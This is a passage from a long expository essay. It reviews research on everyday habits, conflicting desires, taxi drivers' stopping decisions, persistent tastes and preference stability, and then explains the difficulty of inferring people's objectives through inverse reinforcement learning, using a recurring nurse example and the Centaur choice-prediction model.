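Experiments on self-control change people's options and seldom follow anyone for more than a few years. Diaries, door sensors and shopping records cover ordinary life, sometimes over decades, but without an experimental comparison. If the nurse goes to the gym every Thursday for a year, we can't tell from the door records whether she has a habit, a strong liking for exercise or a free evening on Thursdays.

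### What people are doing when the phone buzzes

In *How habitual is everyday life?*, Rebar, Vincent and colleagues (2025) messaged 105 adults in Britain and Australia six times a day for a week. People wrote down what they were doing and rated whether they had started it out of habit, were carrying it out by habit and intended to do it. By their own ratings, they had started 65% of the actions out of habit and were carrying out 88% by habit, and 76% were in line with their intentions.

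According to the University of Surrey's *Our actions are dictated by “autopilot”, not choice, finds new study* (2025), 65% of actions were started by habit, 76% were intended, and 46% were both. On these figures, people intended about 71% of the actions they started by habit (46 ÷ 65) and about 86% of the others (30 ÷ 35). Habitual actions usually matched intentions, but a little less often than other actions did. The university takes the 46% overlap as a sign that people form habits that support their goals, but we would expect an overlap of about 49% (65% of 76%) if habit and intention were unrelated.

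For most of the week, a habit and a utility function predict the same action, so people's behaviour then can't help us choose between them. Habits that people didn't intend to follow are more useful, and they made up 17% of actions according to *Life on autopilot* (2025), a news report on the study.

All these figures depend on people's judgments of their own minds. In an earlier paper from the same project, *Do people rely more on habits when sleepy?* (McLaurin, Gardner and colleagues, 2024), people rated whether they had started an action "automatically" and "without thinking", and the average answer was 4.3 on a scale from 1 to 7. With so many answers near the middle, the share of actions counted as habits depends a good deal on the cutoff researchers choose. *Dynamic representations of theory testing in physical activity using ecological momentary assessment* adds that people have to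 reflect on an automatic action to report it, which may interrupt the process researchers want to measure.

Messages at random moments also catch long activities more often than short ones. If the nurse washes her hands 30 times in a 12-hour shift, for 20 seconds each time, she spends 10 minutes of the shift at the sink. About one random message in 72 would reach her there. The 65% is therefore closer to a share of people's time than to a share of everything they do.

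An older way to identify habits does not depend on whether an action felt automatic. In *Habits in Everyday Life*, Wood, Quinn and Kashy (2002) gave students watches that chimed every hour and counted an action as a habit if the student did it almost every day and usually in the same place.

| Study | What counted as a habit | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wood and colleagues, 70 students, one action per chime | Almost daily, usually same place | 35% |
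| Wood and colleagues, 209 students, all actions at each chime | Almost daily, usually same place | 43% |
| Rebar and colleagues, 105 adults | Felt automatic to start | 65% |
| Rebar and colleagues, 105 adults | Felt automatic to carry out | 88% |

*A New Look at Habits and the Interface Between Habits and Goals* (Wood and Neal, 2007) put the figure at about 45% for students and other adults. The 2025 figures are higher, but the two methods measure different things, so the increase doesn't mean that people have become more habitual. The older method would count a daily phone call that someone carefully decides to make from her kitchen, but would miss something she does without thinking once a week. It does pick out actions that need less attention. In the first student study, students were thinking about something else during 60% of habits and 29% of non-habits.

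McLaurin and colleagues found that people acted slightly more habitually when they were sleepier than usual, and concluded that sleepiness makes people rely on habit. However, sleepiness explained only 2% of the variation, and the analysis didn't adjust for the time of day. People are often sleepy at bedtime and on waking, when they do habitual things like brushing their teeth and getting dressed, so the time of day may explain some of the link.

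### How often desires conflict

Hofmann, Baumeister and colleagues (2012), in *Everyday Temptations*, prompted 205 adults in and around Würzburg, Germany, most of them students, to report their desires seven times a day for a week. They were feeling a desire at half the prompts, most often for food, sleep or a drink. Of the 7,827 desires they reported, 47% conflicted at least slightly with another goal, but only about 20% did so strongly.

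People tried to resist 42% of their desires. They acted on about 70% of the desires they didn't try to resist and 17% of those they did, so about 7% of all desires, or roughly three per person in the week's reports, ended in a failed attempt at resistance. The difference between 70% and 17% may overstate the effect of trying to resist, because people reported their resistance and their behaviour at the same time. Someone who didn't take a nap may say she resisted the desire when she had no chance to lie down.

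Some desires cause far more conflict than others. In *What People Desire, Feel Conflicted About, and Try to Resist*, Hofmann, Vohs and Baumeister (2012) report that conflict, on a scale from 0 to 4, averaged 1.69 for sleep, 0.84 for food and 0.37 for non-alcoholic drinks. People tried to resist 61% of desires for sleep and 44% of desires for food. The strength of a desire was unrelated to how much it conflicted with other goals.

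These reports show that people often notice competing aims, but someone with a single utility function would notice them too. A nap takes time from work even for someone who values both on one scale. Failed resistance is better evidence of a divided person, though a dual-self model in which restraint itself lowers utility also predicts it. People tried to resist less often when someone around them was already doing what they wanted to do (28% of desires compared with 38%). In the few reports from people who had drunk heavily, resistance lowered the chance of acting on a desire only from 66% to 55%.

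People who scored high on a questionnaire about self-control were no better at resisting desires. They reported weaker desires, less conflict and fewer attempts at resistance. In *Beyond Resistance*, Wenzel, Friese and colleagues (2026) also found weaker conflict among such people in four other data sets, with 559 participants in all. They found that people with more self-control were more selective, acting on a desire particularly when it conflicted little with their goals. The data don't show whether people with more self-control planned this or had easier lives.

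If they did plan it, their behaviour could mislead an economist. Suppose the nurse keeps no crisps at home and books her gym sessions for days when she finishes early. Her choices may fit one utility function well because she has arranged her life so that her objectives don't conflict. The function could stop fitting as soon as a new rota brings them into conflict.

### When taxi drivers go home

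New York taxi drivers who lease a cab for a shift pay a fixed fee, keep the fares and decide when to stop. A driver who weighs income against leisure over several weeks should work longer on busy days and go home early on slow ones. In 1997 Colin Camerer, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and Richard Thaler reported that drivers did the opposite. They suggested that drivers aim for a certain income each day and stop when they reach it.

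Suppose a driver wants to earn $300 a day. If he earns $40 an hour on Monday and $25 an hour on Tuesday, he works 7.5 hours on Monday and 12 on Tuesday, earning $600 in 19.5 hours. If he had worked 9.75 hours each day, he would have earned about $634. Camerer and colleagues estimated that the drivers could have earned about 5% more by working the same number of hours every day.

Mistakes in the records can create the same pattern. Economists calculate a driver's hourly wage by dividing the day's income by the hours worked. If he earned $240 in 8 hours but was recorded as working 10, he seems to have worked longer for a lower wage. Camerer and colleagues tried to avoid this by using the wages of other drivers on the same day, but they had only a few thousand shifts.

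In Henry Farber's (2015) study of electronic records of all New York taxi trips from 2009 to 2013, drivers' behaviour looked much more like ordinary maximisation than working to a daily earnings target. Drivers generally worked longer when they could earn more, even when the increase was unexpected. Their chance of stopping rose strongly with the hours they had worked and at most weakly with the money they had made. New drivers who responded least to higher earnings were more likely to leave the trade, and those who stayed learned to respond more.

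Neil Thakral and Linh Tô (2021) then examined when in the shift drivers earned their money. Extra income made a driver more likely to stop if he had just earned it, but the effect was weaker the earlier he had earned it. They explained this with a target that adjusts during the day. Suppose a driver expects to have $200 after eight hours. If he gets an unexpected $50 in the second hour, he gradually comes to expect $250 and carries on. If he gets it in the eighth hour, he is $50 ahead of his target and may go home. Farber's measure of total income combined old and recent earnings, which could hide this effect.

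The $50 buys the same things whenever the driver earns it, so a utility function for total income and hours can't explain the difference. A reward function could, if we count his current expectations as part of his situation. But nobody assigned the fares at random, so a driver who has just had a lucky fare may differ from one who had it earlier in ways the records don't show.

An experiment with bicycle messengers in Zurich removed this problem. Ernst Fehr and Lorenz Goette reported in 2007 that messengers who received a 25% higher commission for four weeks signed up for many more shifts, but brought in about 6% less per shift than they otherwise would have. Their choice of shifts over the month fit the ordinary prediction that people work more when pay is higher. Within a shift, they behaved more like people with an earnings target, although they may also have been tired from working more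 often.

### The gym before lunch

The discounted sum assumes that what someone did this morning doesn't change what she wants at lunch. *Investigating Drivers of Repeated Behaviors in Field Data* (Buyalskaya, 2021) tested something close to this at an American university by matching gym check-ins with cafeteria purchases. Students' ratings of each type of food gave scores from about −0.9 for sweets to almost 1 for water.

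On days when people used both the gym and the cafeteria, lunches eaten after exercise scored 0.047 lower than lunches eaten before it. Buyalskaya suggests that people who have been to the gym feel entitled to a treat. But compared with lunches on days without exercise, lunches after morning exercise scored only 0.014 lower, which could easily be chance, while lunches before an afternoon session scored 0.027 higher. The difference may instead arise because people eat more lightly when they expect to exercise.

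Buyalskaya hesitates to call the link causal. Another analysis used the day of the week to predict when people would exercise. It estimated the effect of a morning session at −1.9, slightly more than the whole difference between sweets and water, but the day of the week probably affects lunch in other ways too.

### Gym doors and hospital sinks

Researchers can measure habits over longer periods without diaries. *What can machine learning teach us about habit formation?* (Buyalskaya, Ho and colleagues, 2023) used more than 12 million gym check-ins and 40 million opportunities for hospital workers to wash their hands. The gym records covered up to 14 years. In the hospitals, radio tags recorded whether workers cleaned their hands as they entered and left rooms.

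They measured habit by how well the surrounding circumstances predict what a person does. For each person, they estimated

P = eᶻ/(1 + eᶻ),

where P is the chance that she acts and z is a weighted sum of circumstances, such as the weekday and the time since her last visit. Suppose the nurse's z is −2 on most days and 1 on Thursdays. Her chance of going to the gym is then 12% on most days and 73% on Thursdays. The method drops circumstances that add little to the prediction, then tests the formula on about 15% of the person's records that it hasn't used.

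To score the formula, we can pair a day she went with a day she didn't, and check whether the formula gave the first a higher chance. The score is the share of all such pairs that the formula gets right, so a score of half is no better than guessing. As a habit forms, this score should rise and then level off. Buyalskaya and colleagues treated the time it took to level off as the time needed to form the habit.

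Caltech's *No magic number for time it takes to form habits* reports that handwashing took weeks to become a habit and going to the gym took months, about six on average. The earlier estimate most people quote, 66 days, came from a study in which 82 volunteers rated how automatic a new behaviour was every day for 12 weeks. The researchers could fit a good curve to the ratings of only 39 volunteers, and individual estimates ranged from 18 to 254 days.

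In Knowledge at Wharton's *What machine learning reveals about forming a healthy habit*, Katy Milkman, one of Buyalskaya's co-authors, explains the variation by how complex an action is, how often people repeat it and what reward it brings. Repetition alone could account for much of the difference in time. Three gym visits a week come to 78 in six months. The hospital records contain roughly 75 chances to wash per shift, so a worker who washes at half of them passes 78 washes during her third shift. The gym habit took far fewer repetitions to form.

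Predictability is an imperfect measure of habit, because a person may be predictable for good reasons. If the nurse finishes early every Thursday and likes exercise, we can predict her visits even if she decides on each one carefully. The method also needs people who sometimes act and sometimes don't, so the main analysis left out hospital workers who washed their hands at more than 80% of opportunities. This excluded workers who always wash, who are perhaps the best example of a habit.

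Buyalskaya and colleagues found that the gym members whose attendance was most predictable responded least to a programme that encouraged them to go. They took this as evidence that predictable behaviour is less sensitive to rewards. We would expect this of habits, but some of these members may already have been going as often as they wanted. The researchers also looked for insensitivity to everyday changes in reward and found no evidence of it.

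It is also hard to tell from records whether going to the gym makes people go again, since someone who likes exercise will go both this month and next. Acland and Levy (2014), in *Naiveté, Projection Bias, and Habit Formation in Gym Attendance*, addressed this by paying people to attend. Attendance stayed higher after the payments ended, which suggests that the visits themselves made people more likely to return. People didn't seem to foresee this effect, although they greatly overestimated how often they would go.

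A two-day strike that closed parts of the London Underground in February 2014 created a natural experiment, because many commuters had to find another route. Shaun Larcom, Ferdinand Rauch and Tim Willems found in travel-card records that about one in twenty of those affected kept to their new route afterwards. Their usual route had apparently been worse for them every working day. These commuters may have had a utility function but never searched enough to find the best route, so a function fitted to their earlier journeys would have misrepresented their preferences.

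### A utility function with a memory

Economists usually model habits as the phone study did, by letting past consumption affect current enjoyment. Buyalskaya and colleagues describe a study in which Ian Crawford tested this idea by applying a version of the revealed preference test to the quarterly tobacco spending of 3,134 Spanish households. A stable utility function could explain the choices of only 24% of households if enjoyment depended on smoking in the current and previous quarters, but 91% if it also depended on the quarter before that.

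Passing the second test is weak evidence for a utility function with a memory, because about 80% of randomly generated data would pass it too. A better test would be to fit the function to a household's first few years of spending and then predict what the household spends after a large change in the price of cigarettes.

### Tastes that outlast a move

Past experience can affect some tastes for much longer. Bart Bronnenberg, Jean-Pierre Dubé and Matthew Gentzkow (2012) studied the purchases of about 38,000 American households, whose members reported where they had lived. Popular brands differ between regions, and people who move face new shops, prices and advertising. Migrants have the same shops and prices as their new neighbours, so a lasting difference in what the two groups buy suggests that the migrants' past still affects their choices.

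About 60% of the difference between the old and new regions disappeared soon after a move. The rest took more than 20 years to fall by half. Suppose one of two leading coffee brands has 80% of their combined sales where a woman grew up and 30% where she lives now. We would expect her to buy it 50% of the time soon after moving and about 40% of the time more than two decades later. People who move may be unusual, but that alone doesn't explain why the difference shrinks so steadily with the years since the move.

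Keeping to a familiar coffee brand costs little, but David Atkin found similar persistence in more important purchases. Migrants within India, for whom food was a large part of the budget, kept buying the foods of their home states even where these were expensive, and got fewer calories for their money than their neighbours did. Those most affected would have consumed about 7% more calories with their neighbours' tastes. A stable utility function can describe these people well, but it has to include where they grew up.

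### Investors who lived through a crash

Ulrike Malmendier and Stefan Nagel (2011) asked whether experience leaves a similar mark on financial risk-taking. They used American surveys from 1960 to 2007 and calculated the average stock market return that each person had lived through, giving more weight to recent years. The weight on the return k years ago was proportional to

(age − k)^λ,

where a higher λ means that memories fade faster. With λ = 1.5, which is close to their estimates, a return from 30 years ago has about a quarter of the weight of last year's for a 50-year-old. Last year's return makes up about 5% of her average, but 8% of a 30-year-old's, so a crash should affect the younger person more.

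People who had lived through poor stock market returns were less willing to take financial risks and less likely to own shares, and those who did own shares put less of their money in them. Moving from the 10th to the 90th percentile of experienced returns raised the chance of owning shares by about 10 percentage points. Age alone doesn't explain this, because whether younger or older people were more likely to own shares changed with the market. In the early 1980s, young adults had seen mostly the poor returns of the 1970s, while their elders also remembered the good returns of the 1950s.

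Someone who avoids shares after a crash may have come to dislike risk, or may only expect lower returns. Malmendier and Nagel found that people who had lived through worse returns were also more pessimistic about the market, so their beliefs might have changed while their preferences stayed the same. But even if only their beliefs changed, they rely too heavily on their own lives, because they could look up returns from before they were born. An economist would need their histories as well as a utility function to predict their choices.

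### How much people expect to change

People saving for a house rely on some idea of what they will want when they live in it. Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson (2013) asked more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 how much their personalities, values and tastes had changed in the past ten years, or how much they would change in the next ten. At every age, people reported more change over the past decade than they predicted for the next. Quoidbach and colleagues called this the "end of history illusion".

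In one study, people said they would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years. Others said they would pay $80 now to see their favourite band from ten years earlier. If tastes in music keep changing at the same rate, the first group offered too much.

The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg objected to the studies in which people filled in a personality questionnaire as they expected to answer it in ten years. If the nurse knows that her sociability score will move by one point but not in which direction, her best single prediction is her present score, so she predicts no change. Ten years later, she will correctly report that she has changed by a point, without having been under an illusion at either time.

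This weakens the questionnaire results considerably. It is a less complete answer to the concert study, because someone unsure of her future tastes should offer less for the ticket. But the prices in that study were hypothetical, and people may remember an old favourite as a band they have grown tired of.

People may also exaggerate how much they have changed. Quoidbach and colleagues checked this against an American survey that had measured the same adults' personalities about ten years apart. The actual changes were similar in size to those that participants in their own study remembered, and larger than those that other participants predicted. This eases the concern about memory but does not answer Ellenberg's objection, because the actual changes also include movements in both directions.

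### Which objectives last

Researchers often call a preference stable when people keep their rank relative to one another, which is a weaker claim than it sounds. If scores at two dates are normally distributed and have a correlation of 0.5, two people chosen at random will be in the same order both times in two thirds of cases, compared with half by chance. Even if everyone kept their rank, each person's preferences could have changed. For example, German and Dutch surveys that follow the same adults for years show that people become less willing to take risks as they age, at least until about 65.

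Measurement error has the opposite effect, making preferences look less stable than they are. Suppose people's scores on a questionnaire correlate at 0.6 when they retake it after a few weeks, when little can have changed, and at 0.42 after ten years. Dividing 0.42 by 0.6 suggests that the underlying preference has a correlation of 0.7 over the decade.

Alexandra Bagaïni and colleagues (2025) combined data on attitudes to risk from 579,114 respondents in 33 long-running surveys. People's ratings of their own willingness to take risks, and their reports of how often they took risks, were more stable over time than their choices in gambling tasks. Stability also depended on age and the kind of risk. The measures agreed poorly with each other, which is more damaging to the idea of a single attitude to risk. If the nurse's answers about investments barely predict her choices between lotteries,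 stability in both would not show that she has a single utility function.

The evidence on patience covers fewer people and usually shorter periods. Meier and Sprenger offered low-income Americans the same choices between sooner and later payments in two successive years. Average patience hardly changed, and the correlation between individuals' patience in the two years was roughly 0.5. A Swedish study followed about 13,000 children who had said at 13 whether they would prefer 900 kronor at once or 9,000 kronor in five years. Those who preferred to wait did better at school and earned more over the following decades. The researchers adjusted for ability and family background, but some children may have chosen the smaller sum because they doubted that anyone would pay them in five years. We also can't tell from one answer at 13 whether these people were still patient at 50.

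Broad aims seem to last fairly well. Olivia Atherton and colleagues (2021) asked 251 people how important goals such as family, money, religion and politics were to them, first at about 18 and again at about 40. How people ranked relative to one another was moderately to highly stable, although on average they rated most goals as less important by midlife. Political commitments can last even longer. Many women who attended Bennington College in Vermont in the 1930s arrived with their families' conservative views and became more liberal there. When researchers contacted them again in 1984, most were still liberal. They had tended to choose friends and husbands who shared their views, which may partly explain why their views lasted.

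These ratings show what people care about but not how much of one goal they would give up for another. The nurse could call both family and money "very important" at 18 and at 40, yet accept overtime at 18 and turn it down at 40 to be with her child. Having a child may change her preferences, as the transformative choices discussed earlier do, or may only give her a better way to spend an evening. To tell which, we would need to know what she would have chosen at 18 if she had had the child then.

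## Inferring objectives from behaviour and predicting choices

The nurse had no child at 18, so no record of her choices shows what she would have chosen then if she had. A reward function might let us predict that choice, because we could work out which option would maximise it in any circumstances. Economists and computer scientists have each developed methods for inferring reward functions from behaviour, and both have found that many different reward functions usually fit the same record.

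### Working backwards from choices

Economists call their method dynamic discrete choice. In an early example, John Rust studied in 1987 how Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, decided when to replace bus engines. A new engine is expensive, but an old one may break down on the road. Rust looked for the costs that would make Zurcher's decisions the best available. The computer scientists' method is inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000. One of its purposes is to give machines goals that are hard to write down, such as driving considerately, by inferring them from the behaviour of people who do the task well.

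Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the two fields now use almost the same mathematics. Each action has a value Q, which is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. People don't always take the action with the highest Q, so both fields usually assume that the probability of an action is proportional to e^Q. If one of two actions is worth d more than the other, the person takes it with probability

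1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ).

If going to the gym is worth 3 more to the nurse than going home, she goes 95% of the time. Economists usually suppose that she always does what is best for her, but that they can't see everything that affects her choice, such as a headache. Many computer scientists suppose instead that she makes mistakes, but serious ones less often than small ones.

These methods can predict well. Researchers at Google fitted a reward function to 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin fitted a model of schooling decisions to Mexican families who received no school subsidy, and it accurately predicted how a subsidy changed the behaviour of other families. These results are good evidence that one reward function can be enough when people have a fairly clear aim. The function isn't always compact, though, since Google's had 360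 million parameters.

### Why the record fits many rewards

We can infer from behaviour only how much better one action is than another in the same situation. Suppose we watch someone in 10 situations with three possible actions in each. The probabilities of choosing each action add up to 1, so we learn two independent numbers per situation, or 20 in all. That is too few to determine the 30 rewards, and we also need to find the discount factor and the person's beliefs about what each action leads to.

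The nurse's gym session takes 6 units of effort today and brings 10 units of well-being tomorrow, so with a discount factor γ of 0.9 it is worth −6 + 9 = 3. A session that takes 1.5 units of effort and brings 5 of well-being is also worth −1.5 + 4.5 = 3. Someone who watched her go 95% of the time couldn't tell whether she finds exercise exhausting and very good for her, or mildly tiring and fairly good for her. We can always construct such alternatives by subtracting some reward from tomorrow and adding its discounted value to today, a method computer scientists call potential shaping.

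The discount factor adds to the problem. The session would also be worth −6 + 9 = 3 to a nurse with a γ of 0.5 if tomorrow's benefit were 18. To distinguish patience from a large benefit, we would have to change the delay. If the benefit came a day later, the patient nurse (γ = 0.9) would value the session at −6 + 8.1 = 2.1 and go 89% of the time. The impatient nurse (γ = 0.5) would value it at −6 + 4.5 = −1.5 and go 18% of the time.

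At the extreme, we can set the reward for each action to the logarithm of the probability that she takes it. Rawat and Rust point out that this always fits perfectly. This is again the utility function made from a record of behaviour, and it is just as useless for predicting what she would do if her circumstances changed.

To infer people's objectives from their behaviour, economists usually make assumptions. They may fix the reward for one action in every situation, for example by setting the reward for staying at home to zero, and assume that people's beliefs match reality. If the fixed reward is wrong, the model still fits the recorded behaviour perfectly but may mispredict the effect of a new policy. In a few settings the reward is obvious. Professional tennis players want to win the game, so economists have inferred servers' beliefs about where to serve and concluded that some of their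 mistakes came from false beliefs.

Varied data can replace some of these assumptions. Haoyang Cao and colleagues proved in 2021 that observers who know a person's discount factor can recover that person's rewards, up to a constant, by watching them in two environments where the same actions have sufficiently different results. Jaap Abbring and Øystein Daljord showed in 2020 that economists can recover the discount factor if they can restrict the rewards in certain ways, for example by knowing that two situations bring the same reward today and differ only in what follows.

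### A maximiser, a minimiser and a fixed rule

All these methods assume that the person is at least trying to maximise her reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what we can infer without that assumption. They split a person into a reward function and a "planner", which is whatever turns the reward function into behaviour, including all her biases. Here are three such accounts of a nurse who always stays when a colleague phones in sick:

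- She maximises a reward R that gives 1 for each thing she in fact does and 0 for everything else.
- She minimises the reward −R, so by her own measure she always does the worst thing possible.
- She has a reward of zero for everything and follows a fixed rule that happens to produce her behaviour.

Watching her for longer doesn't help, because all three accounts would still fit if we knew what she would do in every possible situation.

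Choosing the simplest account is not enough to identify what the nurse wants. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an account's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce it. Each of the three accounts needs only a few more lines than a description of the nurse's behaviour. A realistic account, with sensible goals and human biases, probably needs a longer program because it has to include the size of each bias. In one experiment, for example, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. Reversing the signs of both the goals and the planner adds almost nothing to the program, so simplicity can't even distinguish what she wants from its opposite.

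The claim that the realistic account is longer is supported by arguments but not proved, and program length also depends on the programming language. But the reversal of signs still shows that simplicity alone doesn't determine which account is correct.

The ambiguity doesn't affect prediction, since all three accounts imply the same behaviour, but it matters to anyone who wants to help. Helping the nurse means making it easier for her to cover for colleagues if she is a maximiser, and preventing her from doing so if she is a minimiser. Nobody takes the second possibility seriously, because people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions" and argue that an observer has to start with them, because they can't be inferred from behaviour.

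### How a habit reverses the answer

A less outlandish error in the model of the planner can also reverse the inferred goal. Suppose that on her break, not snacking is worth 1 more to the nurse than snacking. But she has eaten crisps in the same break room for years, and habit adds 2 to the pull of snacking without making it worth any more to her. The difference in pull is 2 − 1 = 1 in favour of snacking, so she snacks with probability

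1/(1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.73.

An observer who assumes she has a single reward function and no habit takes the logarithm of the odds, ln(0.73/0.27) ≈ 1, and concludes that snacking is worth 1 more to her than not snacking. It is actually worth 1 less, and watching a thousand more breaks in the same room would only make him more confident in the wrong conclusion.

The record gives him one equation, value + habit = 1, with two unknowns. To separate them, he needs to observe her in a room that doesn't trigger the habit. If she moves to a ward with an unfamiliar break room and snacks on 27% of her breaks there, the value of snacking is −1, so the habit must contribute 2. This inference holds only if nothing else that affects her snacking has changed. If breaks on the new ward come straight after lunch, she may be less hungry, so he should also record when she last ate.

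Records from her first weeks in the old job would also help. If snacking started at 27% and rose with repetition, that would suggest a habit, although she might also have come to like crisps more. He could ask her each morning whether she wants a snack later. Her answers would be useful but not conclusive, since the Amsterdam office workers' plans for fruit depended on how hungry they were when they made them.

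### How wrong can the model be?

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) identify which errors in the model of the planner still let an observer infer a person's objectives. A method that assumes perfect choices tolerates no such errors, while one that assumes noisy choices tolerates many and still finds the best action as long as the person takes it more often than any other. The nurse's snacking does not meet this condition, because she usually does what is worse for her.

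*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) examines small numerical errors in an observer's model of how someone chooses. If the observer misjudges how noisy the choices are, they still rank the person's options correctly. But even a tiny error about the discount factor or the effects of the person's actions can make the observer infer a reward function almost unrelated to the true one.

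The danger arises when large rewards and losses nearly cancel. Suppose an action brings a reward of 894 today and a loss of 990 tomorrow. With a γ of 0.9 it is worth 894 − 891 = 3, so the person usually takes it. An observer who knows about the 894 but assumes a γ of 0.89 will estimate tomorrow's loss at about 1,001 to explain her choice. An adviser who then used that estimate with the correct γ would value the action at 894 − 901 = −7 and tell her to refuse. In the gym example, the same error would change the session's value only from 3 to 3.1. The theorem describes the worst case, and the damage is probably much smaller for most everyday choices.

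Skalse and Abate (2024) argue in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that some error in models of how preferences produce behaviour is unavoidable, because a complete model would answer most of the main questions of psychology. They cite experiments by Lawrence Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of the planner led to large errors in the inferred reward and better models led to smaller ones. Even partial improvements to these models are therefore useful.

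### When the person discounts hyperbolically

Even a correct model may not be enough if the person's plans are inconsistent. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of someone who can buy a gym membership, then exercise, then enjoy the benefits. The rewards are −1, −16 and 30, one step apart, and she discounts them hyperbolically, by a factor of 1/(1 + t). Before she buys the membership, the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1. Once she has it, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1. If she doesn't foresee this, she tends to buy the membership and then go home.

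A person with quite different wants could behave in the same way:

| | Wants to get fit | Likes having a membership |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for buying | −1 | 1 |
| Reward for exercising | −16 | −1 |
| Later benefit | 30 | 0 |
| Value of buying, at the start | 1 | 1 |
| Value of exercising, at the gym | −1 | −1 |
| Value of exercising, at the gym, with a constant γ of 0.9 | 11 | −1 |

Both buy with probability 0.73 and then exercise with probability 0.27. But without their inconsistency, the first should exercise and the second should stay at home.

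Skalse and Abate proved that this kind of ambiguity is almost universal. In nearly any environment that eventually ends, whatever a person's true rewards are, some other rewards would produce the same behaviour but imply a different best policy under a constant discount factor. The only exception is when that factor equals her own discount for the first step. This holds even if the observer has unlimited data and knows her discount function exactly. Skalse and Abate leave open what happens if the observer has the discount function wrong.

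The proof assumes that we watch her in a single environment, so adding an offer can help. Suppose we let both people book a compulsory session one step in advance. The first values the booking at −8 + 10 = 2 and tends to accept, while the second values it at −0.5 and tends to refuse. We can therefore learn something from their responses that we can't learn from ordinary gym attendance, provided that people understand the commitment offer better than the gym members who signed contracts both to go more and to go less.

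### Models with less perfect people

Rawat and Rust note that economists and computer scientists have done little work on inferring the rewards of people with limited reasoning ability. Several recent models each relax one part of the standard assumption.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) lets the depth of planning vary with the situation. In one task, 52 people crossed a simulated road, and in another, 47 people overtook cars on a simulated highway. The model has one reward function but several policies, whose weights depend on the situation. In the crossing task, these policies add up rewards over 2, 3, 5 or 10 steps and use a learned estimate for everything later. In traffic that was not in its training data, the model correctly predicted 65% of the pedestrians' actions and 72% of the drivers' actions,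 compared with 55% and 63% for the standard method.

Keeping the reward and changing the planner improved prediction substantially. But a mixture of policies is also more flexible than a single one, so better prediction alone doesn't prove that people's foresight varies. The longest horizon on the highway was also under five seconds, far shorter than the horizon involved in saving for a house.

People may also ignore part of the situation. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, simulated a driver who tends to overlook ice. Ice makes the car slip sideways 40% of the time, and the penalty for hitting a parked car equals the reward for reaching the destination. The standard method assumes that the driver sees everything, so it can explain the route only by adding a reward for driving on ice. Even then the fit was poor,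 because the original driver crossed two ice patches about equally often, while the fitted driver mostly used one and sometimes never arrived.

Their method recovered most of the simulated drivers' biases but had trouble with some of the more dangerous ones. They gave the method the true rewards, so it only had to infer attention. If rewards and attention were both unknown, it could be hard to tell a driver who doesn't notice ice from one who enjoys sliding. They have not yet tested the method on people.

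Preferences are also hard to infer when a person is still finding out what she likes. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, describe someone who tries many kinds of film before settling on thrillers. If we assume only that her average loss from bad choices shrinks towards zero, we can learn her favourite by copying her latest choice. But they proved that we can't reliably learn how much better it is than the alternatives, because she may end up watching only thrillers whether her preference is slight or strong.

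We can learn more if she keeps making mistakes and we assume they follow the standard noise model. If she still picks a comedy over a thriller 27% of the time, the difference in value is 1, and if she does so 5% of the time, it is 3. We could not infer the size of her preferences from her error rate without this assumption.

In *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt in complex changing worlds* (2023), Zack Dulberg and colleagues went further and gave each need its own learner. Simulated agents moved around a grid collecting several resources, each of which ran down over time. Some agents learned from a single reward that combined all their needs. Others had a separate learner for each need and took the action with the highest total across learners. The agents with separate learners explored better, without anything added to make them explore, and adapted better when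 the environment changed.

This suggests why a brain might keep its objectives separate even if a single total would be enough in principle. But the divided agent still adds everything up when it acts, so it has a common scale at the moment of choice. The simulations show what works for simulated agents and don't test whether people are built this way.

### Predicting without an objective

If we only want to predict choices, we might not need to infer an objective. In 2025 Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues published Centaur, a version of Meta's language model Llama 3.1 that they trained further on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments. The 60,092 participants made over 10 million choices. Each transcript describes the task in words and then lists what one participant saw and did. Centaur learns to predict the next choice without anyone specifying what the participant wants.

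Binz and colleagues first tested Centaur on the same experiments it was trained on, but with new participants. It predicted their choices better than the specialised psychological models in nearly every case. They then tested it on a version of the two-step task with magic carpets instead of spaceships, a two-option task with a third option added, and logic problems, which were absent from the training data. Centaur still predicted people's responses better than the original Llama did.

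The 64% accuracy that news reports often give for Centaur comes from one test on economic games and isn't an overall score. In the same test, Centaur predicted only 35% of artificial players' moves, which Binz and colleagues took as a sign that it had learned something specific to people.

Critics doubt that Centaur has learned how people think. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that it could recall 256 digits in a memory test, whereas people manage about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions for some tasks with an instruction to always give the same answer. A person would have obeyed, but in some tasks Centaur still predicted the original participants' choices quite well. It may rely heavily on patterns in the earlier choices listed in the transcript. Sabrina Namazova and colleagues had Centaur make all the choices in a task itself, instead of predicting a real person's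 next choice, and found that its behaviour differed systematically from people's.

Centaur's success on new participants still stands, but these findings make it risky to use for a situation unlike its training data. Andrews and colleagues found that compact economic models did better than flexible ones in that kind of situation. Most of Centaur's experiments also lasted a single session. It might predict the nurse's choices between lotteries well, but nobody has shown that it could predict whether she will buy the house. Even a correct prediction that she would snack wouldn't show whether she would be better off without the crisps.

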